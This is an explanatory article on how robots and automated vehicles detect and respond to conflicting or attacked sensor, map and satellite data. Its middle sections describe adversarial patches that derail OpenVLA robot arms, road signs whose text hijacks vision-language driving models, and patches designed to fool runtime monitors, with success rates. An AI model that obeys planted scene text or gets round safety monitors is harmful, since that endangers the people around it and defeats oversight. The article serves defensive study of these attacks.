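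*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing collects data on interference across its fleet, using a monitor that records the symptoms on each aircraft and where they occurred. These records could warn crews about a region before they enter it, but they wouldn't show whether a particular position is false.

Losing the GPS signal can also be dangerous. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medevac plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS. A crew that doubts its position can ask air traffic control for help, but GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* reports that spoofing and jamming have also affected aviation communications.

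### Signals that are harder to fake

Most civilian satellite signals carry no proof of where they came from. Galileo, the European satellite system, offers an authentication service that adds codes to its navigation data. A satellite sends each code before revealing the key that checks it, so a forger gets the key too late to use it. Once a receiver has the key, it can confirm that the data came from Galileo and that nobody changed them.

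The service authenticates the data in a satellite's signal but not the signal's arrival time. An attacker can therefore record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it late without changing the data. A delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 30 m to the measured distance, because light travels that far in that time. A receiver with a stable clock can detect a sudden delay, but a gradual one is harder to distinguish from clock drift. RAIM, the receiver's own consistency check, doesn't solve this either, because the attacker can delay several signals so that they all fit the same false position.

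Comparing the satellite position with the vehicle's own motion catches sudden jumps. A car that can track its movement to within 1% of the distance driven can immediately reject a 30 m sideways jump in its satellite position. But a sideways drift of 1 m for every 100 m driven is within the car's own error, and could take it off a local street in about 90 m. The car therefore also needs a reference that doesn't drift, such as landmarks on a trustworthy map.

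Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors send out their own signals, so engineers can also vary the pulses unpredictably to stop an attacker from preparing false echoes in advance. Suppose a lidar randomly skips one pulse in ten and the attacker keeps sending echoes. Any echo that arrives when there was no pulse is false. The chance that the attacker avoids exposure over 44 scheduled pulses is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, and a lidar fires that many in a tiny fraction of a second.

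An attacker with fast equipment can wait for each pulse and then reply, but the reply can't arrive sooner than a real echo from that equipment would, so the false object can't appear closer than the equipment. The method doesn't expose a real object that someone has placed in the road, and it doesn't work for an ordinary camera, which doesn't send out pulses.

A related method, physical watermarking, adds small random movements to the robot's commands and checks whether they show up in its sensor readings. If an attacker replays an old recording, it won't contain these movements. If the movements have a standard deviation of 1 cm and the sensor noise has one of 10 cm, the expected pattern takes about 2,500 readings to stand out by five standard deviations, or about four minutes at ten readings a second. Larger movements would shorten this time but make the robot less steady. An attacker who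 can see the robot's real movements could copy them into the false readings.

### Printed patches that disrupt robot policies

An attack on a learned policy doesn't need to imitate a valid measurement. It can use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that researchers compute to change a neural network's output. The patch may look like an odd picture to a person, but it can affect the network's output more than the rest of the scene does.

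*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested an 18 × 18 cm patch against a real robot arm running OpenVLA. The patch was in the workspace, facing the overhead camera. It cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. Simple defences alone did not suppress the attack.

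*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used more natural-looking patches against OpenVLA on LIBERO, the simulated household benchmark. Here, any failed task counts as a success for the attacker.

| Condition | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% |
| Ordinary patch | 39.5% |
| Attack patch, physical setting, no access to the model | 79.3% |
| Attack patch, simulated setting, no access to the model | 86.0% |
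| Attack patch, full access to the model | 100% |

The ordinary patch also caused failures, so the 79.3% should be compared with 39.5%. On a real Franka arm, the attack patch made the robot move to a chosen position and stay there. The arm resumed its task when someone removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back, so an attacker could control when it stopped.

OpenVLA is an older policy, and these rates may not apply to newer ones. But researchers are trying to make one patch work on many policies. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch that stays near the objects in a task and disturbs the last internal signals of the action expert, the part of a VLA that plans movements. The patch is also designed for how it looks from two cameras, so adding a second camera may not help much if both feed the same network.

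A runtime monitor might detect the unfamiliar pattern or the lack of progress, but an attacker who knows how the monitor works could design a patch that fools both the monitor and the policy. A safer backup is a separate program that limits the arm's speed, force and reach regardless of what the policy outputs. This can prevent some of the harm from a false movement, but it can't make a frozen arm finish its task.

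### Signs that give a robot orders

A robot that can read may treat a sign as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on systems that use a vision-language model to choose what a vehicle or drone should do. Their software searched for wording and visual styles that would work across many images of a scene. The attacker could query the model and knew its task and system prompt, but couldn't see its weights.

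| System | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Drone tracking an object, simulated | 95.5% |
| Driverless car, simulated | 81.8% |
| Drone making an emergency landing, simulated | 72.8% |
| Real robotic vehicle | At least 87% |

In one driving scene, the model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but it obeyed the sign when the same words appeared in different colours. The model therefore probably wasn't weighing the sign as evidence about the road. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

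*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) separates attacks that change the user's instruction from attacks that put text in the robot's surroundings. The researchers tested the second kind by adding the text directly to the robot's list of observations. They describe their success rates for these attacks as an upper bound, since a real camera would misread some of the text.

The main defence is to treat text in the scene as data. The robot can record that a sign says "deliver parcels here", but it shouldn't change the delivery address because of the sign. Labelling the text as an observation doesn't guarantee this, because the model processes the label, the sign and the user's instruction together and may ignore the label. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore argues for a threat model in which the attacker may control the planner and everything it reads. Under that assumption, the final check on an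 action has to run outside the planner, in software that the text can't influence.

But robots can't ignore every sign. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway ramps partly because they failed to recognise closure signs. One compromise is to let signs make a robot more cautious but never less so. A sign could then close a corridor but couldn't cancel a safety limit. An attacker could still obstruct the robot, and AuthGuard-R cites attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped. A list of planned closures could help the robot spot some false signs.

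### Using the map and the sensors to check each other

A projector can create an obstacle that exists only in a camera image. Suppose someone projects a life-size picture of a crate onto a wall 20 m from a robot, and the robot's vision software judges from the picture's size that the crate is 8 m away. The robot can check this by moving sideways, because its map gives the distance to the wall. If it moves 1 m and the "crate" shifts by about 3 degrees, the "crate" is on the wall, since a real one at 8 m would shift by about 7 degrees.

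A depth sensor makes the check faster. If it measures 20 m in the direction of the crate, the reading matches the map and nothing solid is in between. The evidence against the crate is that its image lies on a mapped surface, not that the map shows no crate. This check can't expose a fake lane line projected onto the road, because real lane lines lie on the road too. An HD map could show that the line is new, but a repainted road would cause the same conflict.

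Sensors can expose a tampered map in a similar way. If an attacker deletes a wall from the map, the lidar data will show the same lasting, local mismatch as when someone builds a new wall. Moving the lanes is more dangerous. If an attacker shifts every lane on a car's map 1 m to the left but leaves the buildings alone, the lidar data still match the buildings, so the position estimate is correct and the innovation test raises no alarm. The car then drives 1 m too far to the left. Comparing the mapped lane lines with the painted ones in camera images would detect the shift.

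If the attacker shifts the map's lanes and buildings together, the map still fits the lidar scans, and the car stays in its lane because its position estimate shifts by the same amount. A satellite position could reveal the error if it is accurate enough and nobody has spoofed it. Sensors can't yet check some map entries, such as a lane beyond a bend or a speed limit with no sign nearby.

A digital signature also protects these entries. The publisher signs the map with a private key, and the robot uses a public key to verify that nobody has changed it since. The robot should also check the version and expiry date, because an attacker could otherwise supply an old map with a valid signature. But a signature doesn't show that the map was right when the publisher signed it. If someone feeds false reports into the mapping process, the publisher may sign the error and distribute it to the whole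 fleet.

Notes that a robot writes for itself are harder to protect. AuthGuard-R lists robot memory as one route for planting instructions. The robot can add a signature to each note to prevent later changes, but a note based on a false sign will still be false, even though its signature is valid. If the robot also stores the source of each note, it can treat "a sign said the corridor was closed" differently from "the lidar measured a barrier" and delete every note from a source that later proves false.

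## What should the robot do once it has found a conflict?

A robot often has to act before it knows what caused a conflict. It can't always wait for certainty, but it can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a needless stop costs S and a collision costs C. If the probability of an obstacle is p, driving on has an expected cost of pC, so the robot should stop when

p > S / C

If a collision is 1,000 times worse than a stop, the limit is 0.1%.

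The delivery robot's map gives a 2% chance that the corridor is blocked. That is 20 times the 0.1% limit, so the robot shouldn't drive in based on the map alone. One "open" report from its sensor lowers the probability to 0.103%, still just above the limit. A second independent "open" report lowers it to about 0.005%, and the robot can drive in.

Suppose the loss from each look is a tenth of the loss from a stop. Looking once doesn't help, because the robot would stop whatever the result, but planning to look twice is worthwhile. It reduces the expected loss, including the small remaining risk of a collision, to about 0.29 times the loss from a stop.

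The limit depends on where the robot is. Stopping in a freeway lane can itself cause a crash. If a stop there is a tenth as bad as a collision, the limit rises to 10%. The formula also assumes that the robot will hit the obstacle if it drives on, so the limit is too low for a robot that can still brake later.

### Either source can report a hazard, but both must clear the path

Suppose the delivery robot has two independent sensors with the same error rates. The table shows what it should do under each limit.

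| Reports | Probability of a blockage | Limit of 0.1% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "blocked" | 99.5% | Stop | Stop |
| One "blocked", one "open" | 9% | Stop | Go |
| Both "open" | 0.005% | Go | Go |

With the 0.1% limit, the robot should treat a path as clear only if both its sensors and its map show it as clear. The rule is this strict because a collision would be so harmful. With the 10% limit, the same rule would stop the robot when driving on is the better choice.

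Applied strictly, the rule can make a robot stop too often to be useful. If two sensors each give a false alarm on 1% of checks, at least one of them does so on about 2%. At ten checks a second, the robot would stop about every five seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row from the same sensor would reduce false stops to about one in 14 hours, if the errors are independent, and would delay a true alarm by only 0.2 seconds.

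Waiting for repeated alarms doesn't help when the false hazard is on the map. If someone has removed a wall, the lidar will measure open space on every visit, but the outdated map will keep the robot out permanently. No sensor can confirm the path beyond a bend, either. The rule also lets an attacker stop the robot by faking a single hazard.

A robot can avoid most of this by updating the probability of a hazard as evidence comes in, instead of letting any one source permanently override the others. It also needs to confirm the path only as far as its stopping distance.

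### How fast to drive on a partly confirmed path

A robot that reacts in time t and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of

d = v t + v² / (2a)

to stop from speed v. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed for a clear path of length d:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a t

A robot that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² can travel at up to 16 m/s with 40 m of confirmed clear path, or 8 m/s with 12 m. A slower reaction lowers both speed limits.

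| Confirmed clear path | Speed with a 0.5 s reaction | Speed with a 2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 16 m/s | 11.6 m/s |
| 12 m | 8 m/s | 4.6 m/s |
| 5 m | 4.6 m/s | 2.2 m/s |

The robot has to slow down as the confirmed distance shrinks. If it is still moving at 16 m/s with 12 m of confirmed path left, it will travel 8 m before the brakes act and reach the end of it at about 15 m/s.

Slowing down also makes a collision less harmful. Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. If the harm falls in proportion, the limit for stopping rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the delivery robot needs only one "open" report to continue.

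### Looking again, re-localising and replanning

Slowing down delays the robot by a few seconds and works whatever the cause of the conflict. The next quickest response is usually to look again from another position, ideally one where the possible explanations would lead to different readings. For example, a step to the side can show whether a dark patch is a hole or a shadow, which another image from the same spot probably can't.

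If much of the map no longer matches what the robot senses, the robot should re-localise before planning a new route, because a route planned from the wrong position may lead it into a wall.

Replanning makes sense when a detour is expected to take less time than checking first. Suppose a detour adds 90 seconds and checking the corridor adds 20. After one "blocked" report, the chance of a blockage is 66%, so checking first adds an expected 20 + 0.66 × 90, or about 79 seconds. That is less than 90, so the robot should check. After two reports, the chance is 99.5% and the robot should take the detour at once. The two options are equal when the chance of a blockage is about 78%.

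### Asking a person during the San Francisco power cut

A robot that still can't resolve the conflict can ask a person. This works well as long as requests are rare and unrelated, but a shared cause can make a whole fleet ask at once.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may ask remote staff to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some delayed replies added to the congestion.

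*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's disclosure that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and made a total of 1,593 stops longer than two minutes. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it.

The other stops still caused serious trouble. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold. SFMTA cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

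Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, as Stanford CIS points out, so staff might have had to move one car before they could free another.

A backlog can form quickly even when remote staff usually have ample spare capacity. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that they can answer 40 requests a minute and receive 10 a minute on an ordinary day, when the cars' problems are independent. If an outage raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes.

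ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told a city hearing the company can now notify its fleet of a regional outage. The cars then don't need to ask for help at dark signals. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* adds that Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise problems. The company did not disclose how many remote operators it has per car or when it would add capacity.

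The outage notice, like notice of a planned lane closure, changes the robot's prior. A dark signal is then far more likely to mean a power cut than a lit lamp that the camera has missed. The notice won't help with events that nobody has reported yet, so the company still needs spare capacity.

A person can also give a wrong answer. 4brad's *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* describes a 2021 ride in Arizona in which a remote operator gave a Waymo car wrong instructions near a coned-off lane. The car stalled in traffic, and twice it drove off as a rescue driver was about to get in. The article recommends immobilising the car when the rescue team is close, and not cancelling the rescue just because the car has started moving again.

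### Choosing where to stop

If nothing else works, an automated vehicle should enter a minimal risk condition. The engineering body SAE defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which quotes this definition, notes that the condition isn't necessarily safe, because the remaining risk may still be too high. For example, a car stopped just beyond a blind bend could still be hit. *Automated vehicles* (2026) also distinguishes minimal risk from safety, and treats getting the car back into traffic, or to a repair shop, as a separate problem.

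Draft United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists four possible outcomes: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. The later options generally put the car in a safer place but require more of its systems to work. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes and steering, while driving to a parking spot requires a reliable position estimate and a correct map. A car that can no longer determine its position may therefore have only the least safe options left.

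For this reason, *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that a car can use the best one its remaining functions allow. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that when a car begins to stop and how it stops both affect safety after a fault.

Some robots can't stop when they find a conflict. A drone in the air still has to land somewhere, and the Schiaparelli Mars lander couldn't pause its descent while its software determined its orientation.

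### A simple controller in reserve

A learned policy is too complex for engineers to verify in every situation, but they can verify a simple program that only brakes. The simplex design combines the two. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, with no safety guarantee
- a simple safe controller, which typically halts the robot
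- a monitor that decides which of them is in control

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller can be simple enough to verify because it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not finish the task.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while recovery is still possible. With the braking figures above, a robot moving at 12 m/s needs 24 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 1.2 m between checks. The monitor should therefore switch to the brakes when the confirmed clear path falls to about 25 m. Switching much earlier would interrupt the policy unnecessarily.

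In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a mobile robot several safe controllers to choose from. Their software calculates the set of states from which each safe controller can recover in the current conditions, which lets the robot keep its high-performance controller running for longer. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller was trained by imitation.

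If a policy can keep proposing actions after a monitor rejects them, the monitor may eventually approve an unsafe one by mistake. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions. If the policy proposes ten unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. They recommend that the monitor first compute a set of actions that it can certify as safe together, so that the risk doesn't grow with the number of proposals.

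A conflict can also leave the monitor unable to tell which situation the robot is in. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for two situations that require different safe decisions:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the risk of approving something unsafe, and β is the risk of failing to approve something safe and useful. The term δ measures how well the robot's observations can distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

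Suppose two corridors look identical to the robot's sensors, but one has a staircase just ahead. Then δ is 0. If the monitor is allowed to approve driving into the staircase at most 0.1% of the time, it can approve the safe corridor at most 0.1% of the time too. If some landmark raises δ to 0.9, the limit for the safe corridor rises to 90.1%. A better monitor can't exceed this limit, but the robot can raise δ by moving to a spot where the corridors look different.

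### Preparing fallbacks with language models

When braking is not the best fallback, a language model can suggest another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes AESOP, a 2024 system that compares the current situation with past experience. If something looks unusual, AESOP uses a language model to choose a response. Its drawback is that engineers have to prepare the possible responses in advance.

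*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, a system that generates its own fallback plans. It does the slow reasoning while everything is still normal, so that it saves time in an emergency.

1. A vision-language model looks for places that match a general strategy, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone, and the software saves their coordinates.
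2. A language model lists about ten kinds of danger, such as high temperature or being near people.
3. A text model measures how close a description of each place is to each danger. A conformal threshold, set from descriptions of safe places, marks some areas as off limits.
4. When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, a planner looks for a route to a saved place that avoids those areas.

On a real drone, the last step took 1.28 seconds on average. Finding landing places took 5.8 seconds, and listing the dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. A robot moving at 8 m/s would travel about 10 m during the last step and 46 m while finding landing places.

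Ganai and colleagues also tested how well FORTRESS recognises dangerous places from written descriptions. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Descriptions | FORTRESS, best text model | FORTRESS, worst of three text models | Best reasoning model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, synthetic | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Road vehicle, synthetic | 90% | 78% | 86% |
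| Walking robot, real | 90% | 66% | 87% |

A different text model did best each time, so an engineer who had to choose one in advance might not have seen any advantage over asking a reasoning model directly. FORTRESS was still much faster, at about 0.01 seconds per check.

The saved landing places are also a kind of map and can be out of date, since someone may have walked onto a roof after the drone last looked. Checking the surroundings again when the alarm goes off reduces this risk. A motion capture system supplied the drone's position, so the experiment didn't test a robot that needs a fallback because it is lost.

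### Learning when to ask for help

KnowNo (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that use a language model to choose their next step. If more than one option passed the threshold, the robot asked a person to choose. This is harder with a VLA, which outputs continuous movements instead of a short list of options.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) studied π0-FAST, a VLA that produces each movement as a sequence of tokens. For every token, their software calculates four measures of the policy's uncertainty. A small network then uses patterns in these measures across the sequence to determine whether the robot should ask for help. In one version, the network learned from recordings in which an expert had labelled every step.

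On familiar tasks, this version of the network judged 89% of steps correctly, compared with 48% for a conformal threshold on one of the measures. Both methods found about 80% of the steps where the robot needed help, but 80% of the network's requests for help were justified, compared with 32% of the conformal method's. When objects had moved or were unfamiliar, both methods did worse, and their F1 scores on step-level labels were similar.

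Another version was trained without expert labels and learned only from whether each run succeeded. In live tests, it interrupted 0.8% of steps in successful runs, compared with 4.7% for the version with expert labels. In failed runs, it asked for help later, after about eight steps instead of six. A company with few human helpers might prefer the version without expert labels if a late request does little harm.

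*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested whether the timing of requests for help matters. Its policy asks for help when a learned predictor estimates high uncertainty. Asking equally often but at random times lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points. The predictor also did better than a measure of the spread of the policy's possible actions.

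With these methods, a robot learns to ask when its policy is uncertain or about to fail. It may not ask if the policy confidently follows a false instruction, as the policies that Hou and colleagues tested often did.

### When should a conflict change the map?

A robot needs much weaker evidence to slow down than to edit a shared map, because a needless pause ends within seconds but a wrong map entry persists.

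A sensible policy is for the robot to store a suspected change in a separate map layer, along with the time, the sensor readings and the estimated error in its own position. Other robots can use this layer to move more cautiously, but the main map stays the same until there is more evidence. Robots can therefore slow down for a reported obstacle immediately, but they keep treating a wall as present until its removal is confirmed.

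Suppose one place in 18,000 has changed, as in the figures for US city streets, and a good detector finds 90% of changes but gives a false alarm at 1% of unchanged places. One report of a change raises the probability that the place has changed to only 0.5%. Two independent reports raise it to 31%, and three to 98%.

But if one false alarm in ten repeats on every visit, three reports raise the probability to only about 4%. Confirmation has to come from a source likely to make different mistakes, such as another type of sensor, a robot with different software or a person. Visits at different times of day can rule out shadows and glare. Each robot should also establish its position without using the disputed part of the map.

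Quarantined entries need to expire. If a fleet avoids a corridor that one robot reported as blocked, no robot will discover that it has reopened. Suppose half of the remaining blockages clear each hour. After two hours, a 66% chance that the corridor is blocked falls to about 17%, and it is probably worth sending a robot to look. The fleet should also keep the old version of each entry and record who reported the change, so that it can undo a mistake.

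### What rules and standards require

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk and must monitor it once it is on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the rules rely on this evidence more than on pass/fail tests. The rules don't apply automatically in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the relevant agreement decides through its own process whether to adopt them.

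The UN rules set out when a vehicle must enter a "mitigated risk condition", but according to the draft guidance, they don't specify how it gets there or where it ends up. SAE's *ADS* (April 2026) pointed out a related gap in the draft rules, which did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that had reached this condition in an unsafe place.

China's standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about where to stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. A car that can't continue must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe.

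California's new rules address some of the problems from the power cut. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. They must also report cars that become immobilised.

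Other standards apply to indoor robots. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop. Manufacturers commonly implement the asymmetric rule in hardware, using a safety-rated laser scanner that can stop the truck whatever its map shows.

Manufacturers largely decide for themselves when a conflict is serious enough to stop for. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), a standard for automated cars, classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition and includes tests for the two simplest, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. It does not cover how a car should detect that it needs to make one of these manoeuvres.
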